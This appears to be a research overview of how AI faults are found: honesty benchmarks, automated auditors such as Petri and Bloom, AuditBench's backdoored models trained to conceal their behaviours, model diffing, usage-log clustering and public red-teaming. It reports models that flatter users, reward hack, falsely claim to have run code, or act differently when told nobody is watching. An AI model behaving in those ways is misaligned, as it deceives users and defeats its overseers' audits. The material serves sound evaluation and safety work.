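A general test of character probably won't reveal that the farmer's assistant gives the wrong appeal deadline. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which subtly harmful legal advice caused emergent misalignment, but those experiments trained models on large amounts of bad advice. The assistant more likely picked up one wrong number from accurate text about another country, which gives us no reason to expect it to become hostile or deceptive.

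### An honest assistant can still be wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It uses questions designed to establish what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The model is honest if its statement doesn't contradict its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. The table applies these definitions to the farmer's deadline, which is really 15 days.

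| Model's belief | What it tells the farmer | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| 15 days | 30 days | No | Yes |
| 30 days | 30 days | Yes | No |
| 30 days | 15 days | No | No |

If a model has the wrong deadline in mind and honestly reports it, the farmer misses the appeal. A dishonest model with the same belief gives the right deadline by accident when it lies. An evaluator who checks only for lies would miss the honest model's mistake, and one who checks only the final answer would miss the other model's lie.

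The assistant in the example is harder to classify, because it answers 15 days in English and 30 in the local language. The benchmark has a separate category for models with no consistent belief, and does not count their answers as lies. An evaluator who doesn't know the law could still find this inconsistency by asking the question in both languages, but wouldn't learn which answer is right.

*The MASK Benchmark* also found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed. Still, the result is a reason not to use either property as a measure of the other.

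A model can also score well on honesty and still behave badly in other respects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried two methods of adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The method that improved honesty more raised the score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of the model's answers to general questions were still misaligned.

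#### Why facts don't carry over like values

A tendency not to deceive people can apply to any subject, but an assistant can only know a legal deadline by having learned it or looking it up. The legislators who chose 15 days could have chosen 10 or 30, and the assistant couldn't work out which through honesty or legal reasoning.

Good habits can help an assistant with facts it hasn't learned. An assistant that routinely checks the current statute before giving a deadline could answer correctly about a land code missing from its training data, as long as the code is online. One that admits uncertainty might tell a farmer to confirm the deadline with the court. These habits could carry over between subjects, and evaluators can test them without knowing every country's law.

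But the assistant also has to recognise when to use them. If the neighbouring country's deadline appears often enough in the training text, the assistant may be as confident in 30 days as in any other fact. An evaluator who sees it express doubt about obscure diseases can't be sure that it will also express doubt about a familiar but wrong answer to a common legal question.

### Which behaviours can evaluators infer?

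Evaluators can generalise most reasonably about broad tendencies within one language and one kind of use. If an assistant doesn't try to deceive people about medicine, money or employment law in English conversations, it probably won't try to deceive them about land law in English either. The inference is stronger if the developer didn't train on similar test questions. Obvious faults, such as open hostility to humans, are the easiest to rule out this way because even a small set of varied questions would probably reveal them.

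Evaluators need at least a small new test when a model changes language or moves from conversation to independent action, because good behaviour has failed to carry over in both cases. They also need one for a different kind of behaviour, such as discrimination when they have tested only for deception. There is little reason to expect minor habits, such as always recommending the same brand of medicine, to share a cause with the behaviour already tested.

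Evaluators can also check whether a tendency carries over by spreading their prompts across many domains. Suppose an assistant is deceptive in one domain in ten, and that 20% of its replies in those domains are deceptive. An evaluator who sends 300 prompts to a single randomly chosen domain has a 90% chance of picking one where the assistant behaves well. Sending one prompt to each of 300 randomly chosen domains leaves less than a 1% chance of missing the problem, provided that the evaluator can recognise deception in every domain.

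This works much less well for facts. The 300 prompts could give a rough idea of how often the assistant makes factual mistakes, but the farmer's deadline would still need its own test.

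## Can automated auditors find behaviours nobody has named in advance?

Writing hundreds of varied tests and reading every reply takes people a long time, so evaluators increasingly give both jobs to AI. An *automated auditor* is an AI system that probes another AI system and reports the behaviour it finds. It can hold hundreds of conversations in a few hours, and might cover subjects that no evaluator had considered.

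The idea goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues had language models write questions to test the behaviour of other language models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the resulting datasets, which has 1,000 statements for each of 135 behaviours, such as agreeableness and interest in science. Each statement was written for a behaviour that had already been named.

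### An automated audit, step by step

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. In each audit, an auditor model runs a conversation with the target model being tested, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools.

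The audit starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed tells the auditor to play someone who is entering a manic episode without realising it and see whether the target will support that person's destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions and a first message from the user, who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The target sees these messages but not the seed.

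If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a milder version, such as a request for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt. It can also give the target imaginary software tools and make up their results.

The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score. It also scores the audit itself, for example on how realistic the scenario was. The current version has more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 qualities to score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Researchers use the scores to pick out the transcripts most worth reading.

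People make choices at every step.

| Step | What the AI models do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Expand a few sentences into a full scenario | Which situations are worth testing |
| Conversation | Play the user, simulate tools, try other approaches | Which model is the auditor, how long it has and what material it gets |
| Scoring | Score each transcript and give reasons | Which qualities count |
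| Review | Sort the transcripts | How many to read, and what to do about them |

The choice of seeds probably matters most. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends collecting ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, then dropping those unlikely to be informative. These sources are sensible, but they favour problems that safety researchers already discuss. The mix of seeds also affects the average scores, and Anthropic calls that mix "largely arbitrary". A low average score for deception therefore doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

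Petri can still find behaviours its seeds don't mention, because one of the judge's categories covers anything concerning or dangerous.

A companion tool, Bloom, has less room to find unnamed behaviours because it starts from a behaviour that the researcher describes. It analyses the description, invents scenarios, plays them out and judges the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. To test Bloom, they instructed models to adopt ten odd habits. Bloom could distinguish the instructed models from the uninstructed ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed just as often.

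### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Nobody has a full list of a real model's faults, so researchers test auditors on models in which the researchers have planted faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in most conversations. Others appeared only in a particular situation. For example, one behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

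The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. It then used a milder or a stronger form of further training to teach the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. The 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths of concealment training gave 56 models.

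The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team did 16 runs for each target and tool.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
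| Chat, plus a helper that has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus any one of the same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

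The helper was another AI model that produced a varied batch of prompts. Without the helper, the auditor used the same techniques poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue raw text, it never did.

One result is close to an example of an auditor finding a trigger that nobody had given it. When the auditor could only chat with the targets, it rarely noticed that they gave Anthropic staff special treatment. But when the targets had to write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

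Giving auditors Petri transcripts can narrow their search towards what one group thinks matters. The seeds in this test's version of Petri mostly involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Auditors that read the transcript summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. The transcripts did help auditors find one behaviour, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

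Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models.

#### From planted behaviours to natural ones

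*AuditBench* is good for comparing tools because the right answer is known, but it is a much weaker guide to how many natural faults an auditor would find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave concentrated traces that are easier to detect than a fault that arose gradually. The best tool was also especially good on models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text leads a model to repeat what those documents described. An assistant's training data is unlikely to include a document describing its mistake about the farmer's deadline, so the tool may have less of an advantage there.

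In other ways the planted behaviours are harder to find than the error in the farmer's assistant. Nobody trained the assistant to hide that error, and anyone who asks about the deadline in the local language has a good chance of seeing it.

The scoring was generous, since an auditor that listed ten common worries about AI without running any tests would presumably be right some of the time. The auditor also knew there was something to find, whereas in a real audit there may be nothing, or 50 things. The success rate also doesn't measure how many false alarms the auditor would raise.

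Finally, the researchers had names for the 14 behaviours, even though the auditor did not. They chose behaviours that worry people who work on AI safety, which are also the kind that can appear in an AI model's training data. The behaviour closest to the farmer's problem is a habit of inventing citations, which applied only to questions about AI safety.

### How an auditor's briefing changes its findings

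When an auditor searches without a named target, the material it receives could strongly affect where it looks. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Audit tools of the trade*, using Petri to audit AI coding agents for harmful compliance, sycophancy and *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task.

Some auditors got no extra material. Others got the code of a real software project, to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. The team ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and material, and three AI judges scored the results. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, from 1 (none) to 10.

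| Auditor and target | No extra material | Real code | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing another copy of itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the same auditor and target produced either an almost clean result or a very alarming one. Across all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25, while the code reduced them to about a quarter.

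Most of the increase came from the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, which the auditors had received along with the transcripts. In the abstract, people had explained what to look for and how to provoke it. The transcripts had at first seemed to have taught the auditors about the target's weaknesses, but most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract.

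The increase disappeared when the team used another group's reward-hacking scenarios, but the effect of supplying code reappeared in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. No human checked the judges' scores, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other, so the individual averages are less certain than the overall pattern.

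It is unclear why real code lowered the scores. It may have limited the range of scenarios the auditor came up with, or the target may have behaved better because the task seemed real, in which case the lower score would be more accurate. An earlier study, *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), gave auditors real instructions, tools and code. This raised Petri's score on a measure of how closely audits resemble real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking. Realistic material therefore doesn't always suppress the behaviour, and evaluators would need to test its effect in each new setting.

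### Finding a hidden behaviour without its trigger

Another method avoids the search for the right prompt. It assumes that a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one, much as a lapsed French speaker gets more from a week's course than a beginner does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give a model a little extra training on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour. The training can change only a small, random share of the model's adjustable parameters, which leaves little room to learn something new.

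In the first experiment, the team planted five behaviours in a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Each appeared only when the model's instructions said that nobody would review its replies. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from clean ones. The team then trained both the altered and the clean models on 450 examples that didn't include the trigger. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, the models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than the clean models in all five cases.

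An outside evaluator may have no clean copy for comparison, so the team also trained each model on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other behaviours. The exception was laziness (leaving part of a list of tasks undone), which none of the models learned well.

The method also worked on behaviours nobody had planted. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the parameters free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model.

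An evaluator who uses this method doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need at least approximate examples of the behaviour. In tests on seven *AuditBench* models, Kane and colleagues used 200 examples on related topics and could still tell the models from the original model. But someone still has to suspect something close to the actual behaviour, and each set of examples tests only one suspicion. The team hasn't measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and doesn't claim that it is ready for real audits.

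### Starting from a difference

Evaluators can also begin by asking what has changed or what looks unusual, without a suspicion about any particular behaviour.

#### Comparing two versions

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of a model. An AI system listed the differences between each pair of replies, grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

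The team compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This change is harmless and easy to overlook, but the method found it without anyone naming it first.

The method missed a more worrying change. Extra training had made one model assume the user was a woman, but the comparison found only that its replies had become shorter and worse. This was because the assumption hardly ever showed in replies to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues also warn that general prompts may miss differences confined to one domain.

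Pope and colleagues used a similar method with a stricter check. Each hypothesis had to help another model tell which version had written replies it had not seen. In a trial with 36 planted personalities, the method identified the right one in every run, even though the prompts were about other personalities.

They then examined a version of Llama 3 8B in which they had edited ten facts. A standard personality test showed almost no change, but the comparison found that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. It also often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union when asked about other subjects. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital, but few evaluators would think to check for this drift after editing a few facts.

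Generating and checking a hypothesis cost about $0.09, so looking for one difference in each of 1,000 domains would cost about $90. Someone would first have to supply prompts for every domain, and the choice of prompts strongly affects which differences are found. When Pope and colleagues examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget Harry Potter, personality prompts revealed no differences, while prompts about people and other named subjects revealed about ten.

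Rare changes are harder to catch because they may not appear in any of the sampled replies. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model so that these changes show up more often.

A comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. If the farmer's assistant gave the answer "30 days" both before and after an update, the comparison will show no difference.

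#### Grouping unusual replies

Another approach is to collect many odd replies and sort them afterwards. The search that caught Qwen claiming to have run code was part of *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of strange behaviour in six open models. The team used automated searches to find prompts that produced bad replies, grouped similar prompts, and repeated them to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. The catalogue has more than 1,300 patterns, some of which appear in about 1% of replies and others in almost all of them.

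Some behaviours would have been very hard to guess. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. Another model suggested an intimate encounter when asked about cleaning grout.

The team chose in advance which kinds of failure to look for: harm to users, inappropriate behaviour, bad advice, misinformation and false claims about what the model had done. But a category such as "inappropriate behaviour" is far broader than a typical benchmark question, and the search filled in details that nobody had specified.

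Grouping failures by subject can hide a common cause, so *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups them partly by how the model went wrong, then has another model describe each group. If an assistant answered questions about land, marriage and tax with a neighbouring country's rules, this method could group the three errors together, but only if something had already marked them as errors.

Developers can also look for failures in real conversations. OpenAI has had models study users' reactions for subtle signs that a reply didn't help, which can reveal problems the users haven't noticed. This method might miss the farmer's case, because the farmer would probably thank the assistant for its clear answer and learn of the mistake from the court weeks later.

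#### Rewarding novelty

A search that rewards success tends to repeat what worked before. Shelar and Desell (2026) observe in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* that automated prompt searches often narrow to a small family of successful prompts. Feffer and colleagues saw much the same in human red teamers who had little time.

*Novelty search* ranks each find solely by how much it differs from earlier ones, as *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) explains. After 50 prompts that produce insults, a 51st would score almost nothing, while a prompt that produces a reply in the wrong language would score highly. *Quality-diversity* search favours finds that are both different and good by some other measure, such as how harmful the reply is. Shelar and Desell use quality-diversity search to diversify a search for toxic text,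 so their work concerns variety within one named harm and doesn't test whether novelty search can discover new kinds of harm.

Someone also has to define what counts as different. Many programs compare texts by general meaning or wording, and by either standard "you have 30 days to appeal" is almost identical to "you have 15 days to appeal". A search using such a measure would reward a poem about the land registry far more than the wrong deadline.

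### When the auditor has the same blind spot

The main objection to automated auditing is that the auditor and the target have learned from much the same text. If the judge has also learned the neighbouring country's 30-day limit, it will not mark the target's answer as wrong. The AI scorers in red-teaming tools have the same problem.

*FailureScope* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that a second model's mistakes may not be independent of the first's. It examined 18 models' performance on 1,253 hard benchmark tasks and found that failures were better grouped by which models failed a task than by the task's content. The models' failures overlapped more than their individual failure rates could explain. Some tasks are hard for every model, so this doesn't prove that similar training data caused the overlap. The study also tested models on answering questions, not on judging answers.

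A second judge adds little if it misses mostly the same errors as the first. Suppose two judges each miss 30 of 100 errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only about nine. But suppose 25 of the errors come from misleading text that both judges learned from, so both miss them, and each judge also misses five of the other 75. Together they would still miss about 25.

The objection is much weaker for behaviour that anyone can recognise. A judge needs no special knowledge to notice a reply in Russian, a sexual remark or an insult. An automated auditor could also compare an assistant's answers to thousands of legal questions in two languages without knowing the law. This would catch the farmer's wrong deadline, but not a deadline that the assistant gets wrong in both languages.

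#### Reference documents

Petri lets users give an auditor "skills", which are folders of specialist knowledge and reference material, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. If a folder contained the current land code, the auditor could list every time limit in the code, ask the target about each one and compare the answers with the text. The evaluator would have to choose the document, but could do so without suspecting a particular error.

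This seems the most promising reply for errors like the farmer's, though a statute alone may not be enough. A court may have interpreted the time limit differently, or another law may extend it over public holidays. The results of Slater and colleagues also suggest that extra material can change an audit in unexpected ways. Before relying on the auditor, evaluators could run a positive control by testing it on a model in which they have planted a few wrong deadlines.

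#### Different auditors and judges

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used two auditors and three judges from different companies' models. Using more than one auditor can help a great deal with drawing a behaviour out. Gupta and colleagues tested a model that became more and more cheerful during a conversation. With GPT-5 as auditor, the gap between that model and a normal one was only about one point, while with other auditors it was about six. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before the main study.

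Using a variety of models helps less with facts that they all learned from the same sources. The models also need to be separate from each other. In *WeirdChat*, Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six models under test. The team reduced the risk from this overlap by giving the judge a detailed list of yes-or-no questions and having people check its verdicts.

#### Specialist review

Those human checks corrected mistakes by the *WeirdChat* judge. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation of self-harm. The reviewers compared their own labels with the judge's, and an AI system revised the questions until the two sets of labels consistently matched.

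Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom's judges with people on 40 transcripts. The best judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. Some of the few serious disagreements involved highly technical or jargon-heavy transcripts. An audit of land law would contain many of these, and a reviewer without legal training could have as much trouble scoring them as the judge.

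A local lawyer could recognise the error, but won't see it if the judge also accepts the 30-day limit as correct and people read only the transcripts it flags. The lawyer should therefore also read a random selection of transcripts that the judge considered harmless. If 10% of those contain a legal error, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. Reading 50 transcripts at half an hour each would take about three working days.

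## What can users and specialists notice that evaluators miss?

A lawyer who reads a sample of audit transcripts sees only the conversations an automated auditor started. Users ask their own questions, in their own languages, about subjects an evaluator may never think of.

In *everyday algorithm auditing*, users detect, investigate and try to understand harmful behaviour that they come across during ordinary use of a system. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) proposed the term and divided the process into four phases. Someone notices a problem and then tells other people about it. Together they test the system and suggest explanations. In the last phase, which some audits don't reach, the company ideally fixes the fault.

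### How Twitter users tested a cropping program

When Twitter cropped the pictures in people's posts, it centred the crop on the part that a neural network predicted people would look at. A researcher named Madland posted a picture from a video call that showed him and a Black colleague, and Twitter cropped it to show only Madland.

After Madland posted about this too, other users uploaded their own pictures, built on each other's results and offered evidence for and against a racial pattern. A few Twitter employees suggested explanations, which the users' tests contradicted. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it, but according to Shen and colleagues, users were interacting with it in ways its makers had not anticipated. In 2021 the company offered a bounty for finding bias in the program (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*).

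Another case depended on knowing Persian. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into the English "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for more nationalities. An evaluator who read only the English would have seen a fluent, friendly sentence.

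Shen and colleagues list 15 such cases. They started from famous ones they already knew and found the rest by searching news and social media, so the list leaves out faults that users noticed but nobody paid attention to. It shows that users can find serious faults, but not how often they do. The people who started these audits were also not typical users. Nine of the 15 cases are credited to a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur.

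### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

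OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, which it described a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Check before release | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Mostly good results |
| Hands-on use by staff experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
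| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers had not named it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good ratings from users than to the testers' unease.

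Staff then watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they were sure something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

User feedback also helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users have little reason to press thumbs-down on a reply that flatters them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can therefore rate a single reply highly and still dislike the model after using it for a weekend.

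The episode is weaker evidence that users find problems nobody has thought of. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related behaviour. But the company had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release.

OpenAI promised to add one. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even when the ratings looked good, and that hands-on testing would carry more weight. It planned to let users who wanted to give direct feedback try models early, and promised to announce even small updates. These changes are sensible, but acting on a tester's unease is hard. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that odd models are common and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

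The correction came quickly in large part because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and the change affected conversations on almost any subject. Two days of monitoring would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that affects a few hundred people a year.

### Who can notice which fault

Some faults are visible only to someone with the right knowledge or many replies to compare.

| Fault | Who could notice it | What they would need |
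|---|---|---|
| A reply in the wrong language | Any user | Only the reply |
| "Congratulations" in place of "condolences" | A user who reads both languages | The original message |
| A husband's credit limit 20 times his wife's | The couple | Each other's limits |
| The wrong appeal deadline | A local lawyer, or the farmer after the court's ruling | The land code |
| Slightly different medical advice for men and women | Nobody, from their own conversations | Thousands of conversations |

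The credit limits come from the Apple Card case, one of the 15. The wife had the higher credit score and the couple filed joint tax returns, so their two limits looked wrong together, although either could have seemed reasonable alone.

Even a group of friends cannot detect small biases. Suppose an assistant advises 50% of men and 47% of women with the same symptoms to see a doctor. An analyst would need about 4,300 conversations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every user would have received sensible advice, so none would have a reason to complain.

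Spotting the farmer's wrong deadline takes a specialist, but specialists may seldom see it. A land lawyer already knows that the limit is 15 days and has little reason to ask an assistant. A lawyer is more likely to find the error when a client shows them the conversation, probably after the deadline has passed. A legal-aid office that meets three such clients in a year might notice a pattern, but three private lawyers with one such client each probably would not.

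### How usage logs reveal patterns

Developers can look for patterns across conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

Suppose the farmer's question is in the sample. An AI model instructed to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns first writes a short summary, such as "the user asked how long they have to appeal a decision about a land boundary". Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and description and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones.

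Two further steps protect users before analysts see any clusters. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, and its accuracy was at least 92% in each of 15 languages, including Georgian and Armenian. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

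The system has found problems that nobody was looking for. Anthropic compared its automatic safety filters with a model's ratings of the same conversations and found that the filters often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. It also found a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

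#### Why small domains disappear

If one conversation in 100,000 concerns the farmer's land law, a sample of a million contains about ten. Anthropic does not publish its minimum cluster size, but if it were 50, the company would need a sample of five million to expect that many. This would cost about $2,400 at the 2024 rate, so cost is not the main obstacle.

Even a larger sample might not produce a land-law cluster for that country. The summaries leave out place names, so questions about land appeals from 50 countries could end up in one cluster. The system doesn't support analysis by geography. An analyst could look at one language within the land cluster, but Anthropic also suppresses combinations of language and cluster that contain too few users.

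These limits protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues treat information that could identify a village of 100 people as private, and in a small country a detailed description of a boundary dispute might identify the family involved. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it does not apply the minimums, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. It could in principle study small domains the same way, but users might reasonably object to staff having that much access in order to check ordinary legal questions.

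#### Opening the logs to outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with the system, each using about 250,000 conversations. If one in 100,000 conversations came from the farmer's domain, a sample of that size would contain two or three of them. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, but Anthropic could not veto findings it disliked, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

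The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, and were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. So the farmer's reliance on an assistant is probably not unusual. But the studies left out business customers and companies that build on Claude, so they would not cover a legal-aid charity's chatbot.

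The logs show what people ask much better than they show whether the answers are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. The reviewing model may also share the assistant's blind spots and miss a real error.

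Small domains may become even harder to see because Anthropic plans to raise its minimums for published clusters "substantially". It made this decision after privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Other systems offer *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost the same if any one conversation were removed. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first way to summarise chatbot conversations with this guarantee. In the version *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes, the system counts keywords in each cluster, adds random noise to the counts, and has a model write a description from the most common words. Noise that barely changes a count of 10,000 can obscure a count of ten. *How are viral trends different from educational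 and commercial uses* (2026) reports that the noise ruled out precise comparisons of the language people used, even for broad categories of image requests.

Developers could still use the logs to decide which topics specialists should check. A large cluster of questions about land appeals would justify hiring lawyers from several countries to check the answers, even if the cluster did not show which country had the problem.

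### Inviting the public to test AI

Public exercises bring in people companies would not normally hire as testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024, all organised with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit where several of the authors worked.

The first exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers chose testers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. At a security conference, these testers attacked office software from four companies. The third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region.

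Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises can reveal harms that depend on local norms, but they give few results to support this. They report that the Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks. That exercise is also the closest of the three to the farmer's problem, because it recruited people for what they knew about a place. A similar exercise could ask lawyers from nine countries to check their own land codes.

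In all three exercises, the organisers decided what to look for. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They argue that the public has little influence on the design of these systems because it gets to test them only after companies have built them. They ask whether the public is being protected or is "a resource being used". They also see educational value in the events, since participants learn how these systems fail.

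#### How AI assistance changes the testers' work

Park and colleagues studied 71 students, most of whom had never done any red teaming. Each student looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, in varying order. In the session with AI help, one program suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report.

| | Alone | With AI help |
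|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students did better with AI help, six did worse, and 35 found nothing with or without it. As a group, the students had already tried every strategy and looked for every type of failure on the study's lists without help, so the AI widened each student's search without widening the range the group covered.

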